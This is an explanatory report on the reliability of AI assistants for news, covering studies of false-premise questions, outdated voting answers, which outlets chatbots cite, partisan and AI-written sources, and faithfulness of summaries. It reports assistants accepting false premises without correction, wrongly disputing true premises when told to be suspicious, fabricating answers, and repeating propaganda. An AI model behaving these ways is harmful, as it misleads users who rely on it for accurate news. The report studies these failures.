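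One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name, Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., and cited a page about him. It did not mention that the son was alive, so a user who had confused the two men would not have learned of the mistake.

The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but between 19% and 70% on questions altered to include a false detail. The researchers separately checked whether each chatbot had flagged or corrected that detail in its reasoning.

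| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score about 17% with six options. Claude flagged far more of the false details in the questions than Grok did but chose far fewer correct answers. The researchers conclude that detecting a false detail and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. Grok's searches often returned the correct facts even when it hadn't flagged the false detail. Claude often flagged it but then failed to find the correct information or chose a wrong option.

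The scoring may have contributed to this pattern. To be marked correct, a chatbot had to abstain by choosing an option such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer." It could choose that option merely because nothing it had found matched the others, without realizing that the question was faulty. It could also notice the mistake, correct it, and lose the point by answering. For example, one question asked what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation." The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A reply that gave 53% and corrected the name would serve a real user well, but choosing 53% apparently counted as an error on this test.

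The flagging rate is arguably the more useful column for readers, because someone who learns that their question contained a mistake can look again, even if the chatbot's answer is poor. GPT-5 gave no such warning for 64% of the false details. Each chatbot was tested on only 100 questions, all in English and all altered in the same way, so these numbers are a rough guide to how fragile the systems were. They don't show how often ordinary questions go wrong.

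An assistant can also wrongly reject a true premise in a user's question. In the EBU study, Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini denied that any had been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

Telling a model to be suspicious makes this worse. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on general questions rather than news. When instructed to challenge false premises, the model disputed 74% of them but also 57% of sound premises, and at one point denied that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. The instruction made it more willing to object but no better at telling which questions deserved it. When a separate detector decided which questions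 the model should challenge, it disputed only 14% of those with sound premises, but also fewer of those with false ones (42%).

Some models instead make up answers when they should decline. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a commercial model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as those about things that don't exist. It refused less than 1% of answerable questions. Other small models invented answers much less often, so small size alone doesn't explain the result.

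### Tests of newer models

Chatbots have done better in later tests with false premises. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each, and asked six chatbots all 30 in English. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

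This is much better than GPT-5's 19%, but the task was easier in one important way. These were well-known false stories that NewsGuard had already researched, so a search had a fair chance of finding a page that addressed the claim directly. A search is unlikely to find a fact check of a user's own mistake, such as confusing Jesse Jackson with his son. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who has audited some of the same chatbots, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

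AI models can still give misinformation after a fact-checker has published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles about them.

A system can also find a worse page because of the language of the question. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, repeated the false claim that more than a third of the population had. Its source was the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. When NPR asked a similar question in English, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The two tests used different chatbots, so language may not be the only reason the answers differed.

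Outdated answers are still a problem. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six newer models, with web search enabled, on questions about voting in ten American states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They ran the test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. They chose the states partly because voting rules there had recently changed or might soon change, so an old page was especially likely to mislead.

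In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The remaining answers, about 12%, were outdated or wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in a fifth of its English answers, sometimes with dates from the 2024 election. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late.

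GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 were well behind, at 64% and 66%. Forum AI had also found ChatGPT the most accurate and Claude and Grok much less so. In the BBC test, however, Grok was near the top and GPT-5 was next to last. GPT-5.5 may be better than GPT-5. The tasks also differ, since a long written answer has more room for errors than a multiple-choice question, which needs only one correct detail. Until the same models take both kinds of test, it isn't safe to name any one chatbot as the most reliable for news.

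De la Fuente and colleagues also asked the same questions in Spanish, and the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. All six models did worse. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%, but most of the decline came from answers that got the main point right but left out exceptions or details a voter would need to act on it.

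## Which outlets the answers draw on

Even when a search works, an assistant may not use the outlet that did the reporting. For the Westmouth pool, it might use a bigger paper's rewrite of the Gazette's report, or a website that a council candidate set up to look like a newspaper. Both could report the vote correctly, but the Gazette gets no credit or visitors if the assistant uses the rewrite, and the candidate's site may leave out facts that don't suit the candidate.

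### The news outlets that assistants cite most

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) counted the links in 24,069 conversations that people had with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. The conversations took place on a website that shows users two models' answers and asks which is better, so the questions came from users, not a researcher. Of about 366,000 links, 9% went to news outlets. The table shows the five outlets that each company's models linked to most, as shares of that company's news links.

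| OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 22.8% | Indiatimes, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Associated Press, 12.2% | Forbes, 2.5% | Yahoo, 2.7% |
| Financial Times, 7.0% | Al Jazeera, 2.5% | 163.com, 2.0% |
| Axios, 6.7% | CBS News, 2.0% | Sohu, 2.0% |
| Time, 3.9% | Associated Press, 2.0% | New York Times, 1.7% |
| Top 20 outlets: 67.3% | Top 20 outlets: 31.9% | Top 20 outlets: 28.5% |

OpenAI's models linked to two news agencies for more than a third of their news links. Perplexity's models linked to 1,430 outlets, about twice as many as OpenAI's. Models from the same company had similar linking patterns, so the differences seem to come from how each company builds its search.

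Depending on the company, 73% to 85% of the links went to outlets that Yang classifies as centrist, 14.5% to 26.3% to left-leaning outlets, and at most 1.2% to right-leaning ones. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The classification depends on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, not on what the outlet publishes. As a result, it oddly places the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC on the left, but the gap is too large for a few strange labels to explain.

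The outlets were mostly reputable. Of the links to outlets with a quality rating, about 90% to 96% went to those in the upper half of the scale. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets had a measurable effect on which answer users preferred. They tended to prefer the longer one. A company that chose better outlets might therefore not get better user ratings.

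### Licenses, lawsuits and blocked crawlers

OpenAI's business partnerships may help explain which outlets its models cite most. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, it named the news organizations it was working with, many of which had licensed their articles to it for a fee. They included Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Time, the Atlantic, Le Monde and Prisa, the Spanish publisher of El País and the sports daily AS. Those eight outlets received about 53% of the OpenAI models' news links in Yang's data. Perplexity's models answered questions from the same pool of users, but only 2.4% of their news links went to Reuters and the Associated Press combined.

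Yang did not test the effect of licenses, and news agencies would rank high in many systems without them. A license doesn't guarantee links. News Corp had a licensing deal with OpenAI, but its Wall Street Journal is not among the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most.

A lawsuit may have the opposite effect. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, is also missing from OpenAI's top 20, although it came fifth for Perplexity. A publisher that sues an AI company is likely to block the company's crawlers too, so it's hard to tell whether the lawsuit or the blocking kept the Times out.

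The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found that the BBC, the national broadcaster, was absent from ChatGPT's answers about UK news. The BBC normally blocks AI crawlers, yet it was Perplexity's most-cited news outlet in Yang's data. A blocked outlet can still be cited because a robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore, and because a system may find the outlet's articles through another company's search index.

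*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites 2025 research that found reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Each publisher may have a good reason to block them, especially if nobody is paying it. But when many of the better sites do so, the pages that remain available are worse on average.

Publishers found it harder to refuse Google. When Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews in March and April 2026, a site could stay out of them only by using general search controls, which also affected how it appeared in ordinary results. A newspaper that needed visitors from Google could hardly risk that. Google began testing a separate switch in June, after their study.

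### The language and subject of the question

The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC) has tested how AI assistants' sources change with the language of the question. For MJRC's *AI Information Map* of Hungary, researchers put 20 questions to the free versions of ten assistants, in English and Hungarian and in thousands of wordings, from June 2025 to April 2026. They archived about 320,000 answers, but the published percentages come from a sample of 400, or 40 per assistant, in which they recorded 4,435 uses of a source.

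Hungary's Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of the citations when the question was in Hungarian, but only 3.7% when the same question was in English. English-language titles such as Daily News Hungary made up part of the difference, with 7.5% of the citations for the English question. A foreign diplomat or investor who asks in English will therefore see very little from the newsrooms that break most Hungarian stories.

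Overall, the most-used sources were the websites of European Union institutions (4.7% combined), Reuters (3.7%) and Wikipedia (2.7%). Telex, the highest-placed Hungarian newsroom, had 2.4%. Television hardly appeared, probably because broadcasts leave less text for a search engine to find.

The assistants also differed in the sources they used. ChatGPT took 31% of its citations from EU institutions and Reuters and used 138 different sources in its 40 answers. Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, used 518, though it linked to only about one in eight of the sources it named. DeepSeek was the only assistant with the Russian state news agency TASS among its most-used sources. In Romania, where MJRC archived about 360,000 answers, its *AI Information Map Romania Released* likewise reports that no single outlet dominates.

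The sources also varied with the subject of the question. For questions about culture, sport and local life, the websites of four city governments, taken together, were the leading source, ahead of the local press. MJRC suggests that town halls publish their listings in a form machines can read easily. For political questions in Hungarian, 3.4% of the citations went to the website of the Tisza Party, which won the April 2026 election.

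Assistants sometimes use outlets that they advise users to treat with caution. Seven of the ten gave such a warning about Index.hu, a large Hungarian news site, usually because of a change of ownership, yet it was the tenth most-used source in the study. The warnings appeared mainly when users asked which outlets to trust, and answers about events in Hungary used Index.hu without a warning.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

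Some political groups run websites that look like independent local newspapers. Journalists call these "pink slime" sites. In September 2026, two analysts from NewsGuard reported in Politico magazine that chatbots often cite them. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their main figures. NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots about the midterm elections, and 48.2% cited at least one such site. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan.

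NewsGuard's 48.2% depends heavily on how it chose its questions. It started with 12 pink slime sites, six on each side of politics, and asked the chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered, so a partisan page already existed for every question. The 48.2% measures how often chatbots fail to avoid such a page when one exists. The rate for election questions in general is probably much lower.

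The 168 answers work out to 24 per chatbot. ChatGPT cited pink slime sites in 17 of its answers and Grok in seven, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbots in between are too close to rank, with Copilot and Perplexity at 13 each and Claude at 12. Most of these answers also cited other sources, but 13 of the 168 cited only pink slime sites in the text. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more.

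NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells labels that tell users whether a news source is reliable, and that these are easier to sell if chatbots can't recognize partisan sites. This interest casts little doubt on the count, since anyone can check whether an answer cites a given site, but it is a reason to look closely at the questions put to the chatbots.

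NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots by testing them on false claims already in circulation. It presents each claim in several ways, including a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. These are failure rates on hard cases, some of them deliberate attempts at misuse, so they don't show how often chatbot answers about the news are false overall.

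In its own test, NPR found the pink slime problem with a different set of sites. In October, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers about key House races drew on a network of websites of unknown origin. Nineteen answers, about half of the total, cited at least one article from the network, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

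NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan," and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann. Nine similar sites each promoted a single Democrat other than McCann, and NPR could not find out who ran any of them.

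The Beacon's hidden page code labeled its stories as news articles, which may have helped them pass as journalism. But Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so a search company can keep them out. Google's decades of experience fighting websites that try to trick its rankings probably help.

### Pages written by AI

An assistant may also cite a page that another AI model wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classed about 16% of these as AI-generated.

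The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because in a trial run Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. It correctly passed all 200 human-written texts in the same trial.

An AI-written page can be accurate, and Pangram can't detect whether a person checked it. Some of the pages were on a US government archive of medical papers, and others belonged to established publishers such as the Times of India. But 28 came from Factually, a site whose homepage calls it an "AI-powered research tool" and says "accuracy is hard." If a model invents a detail on a page like that, a second model can repeat it with a citation, and the reader will think the detail has a source.

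Few of the questions were about the day's news, and news outlets were barely present among the 25 most-cited websites, so the 16% can't be read as a rate for news answers. About 97% of the AI-written pages were on sites outside the top 25, and two-thirds of the sites with any AI-written page had just one. A company wanting to exclude these pages would have to check them one by one, because a list of banned sites would miss most of them.

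### How AI answers compare with ordinary search

Search engines can lead people to the same bad pages as chatbots, and propagandists have tried to exploit both. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, more to influence chatbots than human readers. Some imitation news sites are convincing. In NewsGuard's test on the Taiwanese petition, Copilot cited a story on AmigoNews.net, an English-language site that NewsGuard says belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites.

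In the July 2026 test with NewsGuard, NPR compared the six chatbots with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, using the same 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. For this comparison, an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets at about the same rate as the search engines linked to such outlets.

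Both standards are lenient. A search engine could pass with one accurate link at the bottom of the page, which many people would never click, and a chatbot could pass with a late warning. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video made to look like the magazine's work. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Including Yandex may also have made search engines look worse, since many of the falsehoods were Russian.

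The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links, mostly because of Bing. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the false story most of the time. Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk it, but they appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so that result comes from 14 answers at most. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. This is a fair objection to the failure rates, but it matters less for the comparison because every product faced the same questions.

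On everyday searches, Google's AI Overviews cite fairly credible sources. Xu and colleagues used a website credibility score that runs from 0 to 1, on which Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.41. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of results. Much of the gap probably comes from social media and other sites where users post their own material, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the Overviews' citations.

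An earlier study by Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, using a measure that sorts sites into a few broad classes. Xu and colleagues also tried three other measures; two confirmed their result and the third showed no significant difference. All such scores leave out many sites, and theirs covered only 60% of the Overviews' citations and 49% of the links.

About 30% of the sites cited in Google's Overviews did not appear on the first page of results, and these were slightly more credible than the rest. But people pay most attention to the top of a results page, and the first link had an average credibility score of 0.78, against 0.74 for the Overviews on the same searches. The two were almost equal when averaged over the first five links, and the Overviews scored higher over the first ten.

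## How errors enter when the model writes the summary

A system can find the right report and still misstate it. In the test on BBC news, few of the wrong answers came from misreading the right page, but each question asked for a single detail. To summarize a whole report, a model has to leave things out, join facts that the reporter kept apart and find shorter wording, and any of these steps can change the meaning.

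### What early news summarizers added

Researchers measured this problem before ChatGPT existed. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used 500 articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. For each of the 500 articles, the study used the journalist's summary and one from each of four AI systems. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any words that the article did not support.

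The annotators sorted the errors into two kinds. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic error adds something not in the source. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had just won the contest to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and that Labour's Sadiq Khan would probably be his main rival. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor of London. This is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but not that he had held it. Another system called the winner Nigel Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic error because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article.

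| Who wrote the summaries | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI systems | 17% to 20% | 63% to 72% | 73% to 79% |
| BBC journalists | 7% | 73% | 77% |

The journalists' sentences contained unsupported details about as often as the systems' did, but this was because XSum treats the opening sentence of each BBC story as the summary and the rest of the story as the article. An opening sentence often gives a name, place or date that the reporter doesn't repeat. The opening sentence of the Goldsmith story, for example, said the election was in 2016, which the rest of the story didn't mention.

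Researchers call the human-written summaries in such a collection references, and they call a reference noisy if its article doesn't fully support it. The systems had learned from about 204,000 pairs of articles and summaries. Training rewarded them for predicting the journalist's words, even those with no basis in the article. So a system could learn that a summary usually includes a name or a year, and add a likely one when the article had none. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) re-examined the journalists' summaries and found that many of the unsupported details were names and quantities.

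The journalists' extra details were presumably true, although Maynez and colleagues did not check them. More than 90% of the systems' additions were false. The researchers argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true and more useful, but acknowledged that their field had not agreed on this.

Noisy references can't explain all the errors, since the systems made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists did. The most faithful system trained on the same pairs as the others, but had first learned from a large body of general text.

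### What changed with large language models

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, could summarize an article from an instruction such as "Summarize the above article in 2 sentences." It didn't need to be trained to imitate a collection like XSum, so it was less likely to pick up that collection's faults. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared it with two other systems on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022. Three people per article chose the best and worst summaries, and overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's. For around 30% of the BBC articles, the system trained on XSum produced a summary so poor (for example, "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus") that the researchers had to find or generate a replacement.

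Participants in that study chose the summary they would like to see while browsing the web. They were not checking each sentence against the article, so their preference is only weak evidence that the summary was faithful.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of news summaries in which Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions made a large difference. They also found that people judged the models' summaries about as good as those by professional freelance writers.

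Liu and colleagues' own test was less favorable to the models. It compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, using five collections of documents, one of them news. Crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing who or what had written it. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and on how much information they conveyed. GPT and Claude scored slightly higher than humans on coherence.

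This may help explain why readers in earlier studies liked AI summaries so much, since smooth text can impress readers even if it is less faithful. It can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers in the 2026 test also preferred the human summaries overall, in 66% to 90% of comparisons depending on the model. These figures combine all five collections, so the gap for news alone may differ.

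### How often browser summaries depart from the article

Several web browsers now offer to summarize whatever page a reader has open. These summaries are a good test of the writing step because no search is involved. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had three browsers each summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in February and March 2026. The browsers were Google Chrome, which uses Gemini; Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot; and Perplexity's Comet.

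The researchers had GPT-5.5 split the summaries into sentences and label each one. A sentence counted as supported only if the article backed up every fact in it. Otherwise, the model labeled it contradicted or, if the article didn't show whether it was true, unverifiable. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with no faulty sentence |
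|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the summaries are broadly accurate, and more so than the BBC and EBU studies had suggested. That is a fair conclusion about single sentences, of which roughly one in six was faulty. But the summaries in their sample averaged about ten sentences, and only about a quarter of them had no faults. The EBU counted faulty answers rather than faulty sentences, so its 45% is not directly comparable with the browsers' 17%.

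Most of the faults were small, however. A human annotator examined the 163 faulty sentences in the sample and sorted them by type.

| Type of fault | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Credits a statement or action to the wrong person or group | 51 |
| Stretches what the article implies | 37 |
| Uses inaccurate wording | 27 |
| Adds background information | 19 |
| Includes material from elsewhere on the web page | 19 |
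| Makes something up | 9 |
| Corrects a mistake in the article | 1 |

The added background was mostly true, unlike the additions in 2020. The summary also corrected the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, because the article had given a chapter title instead. This counted as a contradiction because the test measures faithfulness to the article.

The nine inventions make up about 1% of the 880 sentences, but each was in a different one of the 90 summaries, so a person who reads ten of these summaries can expect to find about one invented claim. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of labeled AI summaries, classes unsupported material as "benign" when it is harmless and "questionable" when it is hard to judge.

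The browser test does not count omissions, so a summary could leave out an article's most important fact and still score 100%. It also excludes cases in which a page blocked the article until visitors proved they were human. Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary anyway. The researchers discarded 628 Chrome responses because such a check had appeared on the screen, compared with seven each for Edge and Comet.

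### How a sentence changes its meaning

In these invented examples from Westmouth, the summaries contain six common distortions.

| Distortion | The report | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | A committee has proposed closing the pool. | Westmouth is closing its pool. |
| Wrong person | Reed said the pool loses money. Ahmed said it needs repairs. | Reed and Ahmed said the pool loses money and needs repairs. |
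| Invented cause | The pool's manager resigned on Monday. The council voted on Tuesday to close it. | The council voted to close the pool because its manager had resigned. |
| Opinion as fact | A swimming coach called the closure a disaster for children. | The closure is a disaster for children. |
| Satire taken literally | A humor column proposed flooding the town hall so that councillors could swim. | A proposal would turn the town hall into a swimming pool. |
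| Added commentary | The council voted seven to four to close the pool. | In a short-sighted decision, the council voted to close the pool. |

Qualifiers are easy to lose because a sentence usually reads just as well without them. Some limit where or to whom a fact applies. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalog of errors from the EBU study, includes ChatGPT's statement that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe," when the figure was for the UK alone. Gemini told the BBC that a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them.

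A summary can also lose a hedge when it shortens a long argument. An MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks," with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic. According to Xia and colleagues, the browsers' summaries opened by flatly stating that the checks were almost certainly not coming. The article may well support that conclusion, but readers of the summary alone won't see how the writer reached it.

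The example with Reed and Ahmed follows a pattern that Xia and colleagues often saw in the browser summaries. The model merges two people's statements into one sentence to save space, so each person appears to have said both things. This is unfair to Reed, but a checker will call the sentence unverifiable rather than contradicted unless the article shows that Reed disagrees about the repairs.

A model can also attach a detail to the wrong thing. Gemini, for example, presented the reason for a set of tariffs as one of the goods they covered. In a response to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, it wrote that Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico "on certain goods, including fentanyl-related items." The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

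Replacing a word with a near-synonym can introduce an error. Perplexity wrote in a response to LRT that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. LRT's evaluator suspected that the error came from a source that described Putin as having *ruled* for 25 years, which included four years as prime minister. ChatGPT wrote in a response to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience. The source had suggested that he lacked preparation, which a politician can fix much faster.

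AI assistants also make mistakes about what caused an event and the order in which things happened. In describing the controversy over whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot linked the public reaction to his resignation as a presidential adviser, but the German broadcaster ZDF found no evidence that one had led to the other. ChatGPT changed the order of events in the case of Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. It wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had begun doing so while his appeal was under way. The BBC's evaluator called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police," presumably because it implied that the police had waited for the court.

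An assistant can also treat a source's lack of coverage as evidence that something did not happen. Asked in Georgia about Musk's gesture, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not made a Nazi salute.

With opinion and satire, the model may repeat the words correctly but leave out the context a reader needs to interpret them. In the earlier example of Radio France's joke about Musk, the main error was that Gemini didn't mention that the program was satirical. The model can also present commentary without a source. ChatGPT, for example, told RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation was "a turning point in French politics," a judgment a newspaper would normally attribute to a named analyst.

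Browser summaries more often err in the opposite direction, by toning opinions down. For example, Comet wrote that an article *argues* that blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it *discusses* whether Trump was responsible. Edge gave more neutral summaries to 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two groups. If an article is an opinion column, its summary should convey the opinion.

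### Combining several reports

A summary of several reports can be wrong even if each of its details comes from a real article. Suppose a river floods Westmouth on a Monday and a system retrieves these three reports.

| Outlet and day | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Westmouth Gazette, Monday | Three people have died in Westmouth and 40 are missing. |
| Coast Herald, Tuesday | The death toll in Westmouth has risen to seven. Twelve people are still missing. |
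| County Post, Wednesday | Nine people have died across the county, seven of them in Westmouth. |

A model summarizing news reports might write, "Nine people have died in Westmouth and 40 are missing." Both numbers appear in the reports, but the nine deaths are for the whole county and the figure of 40 missing is two days out of date. It was never true that nine people had died in Westmouth while 40 were missing there. A checker who looks for each number separately will find both and may pass the sentence.

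The model could also add Monday's death toll to Tuesday's and report ten deaths, although Tuesday's seven already include Monday's three. Or it could write that outlets disagree about whether three, seven or nine people died, even though the three reports don't contradict each other.

A better summary would be: "Nine people have died across the county, seven of them in Westmouth, the County Post reported on Wednesday. As of Tuesday, 12 people were missing in Westmouth." The second sentence needs its own date because Wednesday's report doesn't mention the missing. To write this, the model needs the date of each report and the area each number covers. If the system gives it passages without dates, it can't reliably identify the latest toll.

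Reports can also conflict in ways that dates can't resolve. *GlobeSumm* (2024), a collection of news reports in many languages, distinguishes between updates over time, differences in perspective, and plain mistakes in an article. An early death toll from floods and landslides in Rwanda is an example of the first. Under its guidelines, people writing summaries should not judge who is right when perspectives differ, but they may correct plain mistakes. So if Westmouth's council says its flood barrier worked and residents say it failed, a summary should give both accounts and attribute each one. It should not choose the most recent statement, as it would for a rising death toll.

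The assistants in the EBU study had trouble with developing stories, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The Finnish broadcaster Yle concluded that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. The study can't separate these mistakes from search failures, since an assistant may have found only an old report.

Experiments that give the model the articles avoid this uncertainty. One of the five collections in Liu and colleagues' test contains sets of news articles about the same event. The human lead in faithfulness grew on all five collections when the researchers compared the models with newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training. The models also kept closer to the order of the source text than people did, and shortened it less. Reorganizing is useful when, for example, the latest toll is in the third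 report.

Instructions may help a model summarize conflicting reports. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to skip whatever the articles agree on, explain where they differ and state what each source reports. The prompt also tells the model not to worry about length. A reader who asks for two sentences on a flood does limit the length, and the explanation of why the reported numbers differ is an obvious thing to cut.

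### Whether reasoning models are more faithful

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. This has made them much better at mathematics and programming, but the evidence is mixed on whether it improves their summaries.

In late 2025 Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, published a test in which models summarized more than 7,700 texts. Vectara instructed the models to use only the passage and infer nothing, and a detection program then scored each summary as faithful or not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, did best, with unfaithful summaries for 3.3% of the texts. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's new reasoning model, and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Rates were higher for longer and more complex texts.

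These rates are much lower than the share of browser summaries with at least one faulty sentence, but the two tests are very different. The browsers used their own default instructions, which may leave more room for background information, and the researchers checked every sentence of the browsers' summaries. Vectara's texts also included legal and technical documents, so its rates are not specific to news.

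On another leaderboard, by contrast, some reasoning models hallucinate less than non-reasoning ones. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which covers models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, gives hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models, compared with 15.9% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o. But the reasoning model o3-mini, at 12.5%, did slightly worse than the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, at 11.9%.

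Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested three reasoning models and eight ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to work in steps, such as drafting a summary and then revising it. The eight datasets they used included single news articles and groups of related ones. GPT-5 had the best average scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness, and the reasoning models' lead was clearest on long texts. The step-by-step prompts often made GPT-4.1's summaries more like the human references but less faithful to the source. A plain request to summarize often did as well or better.

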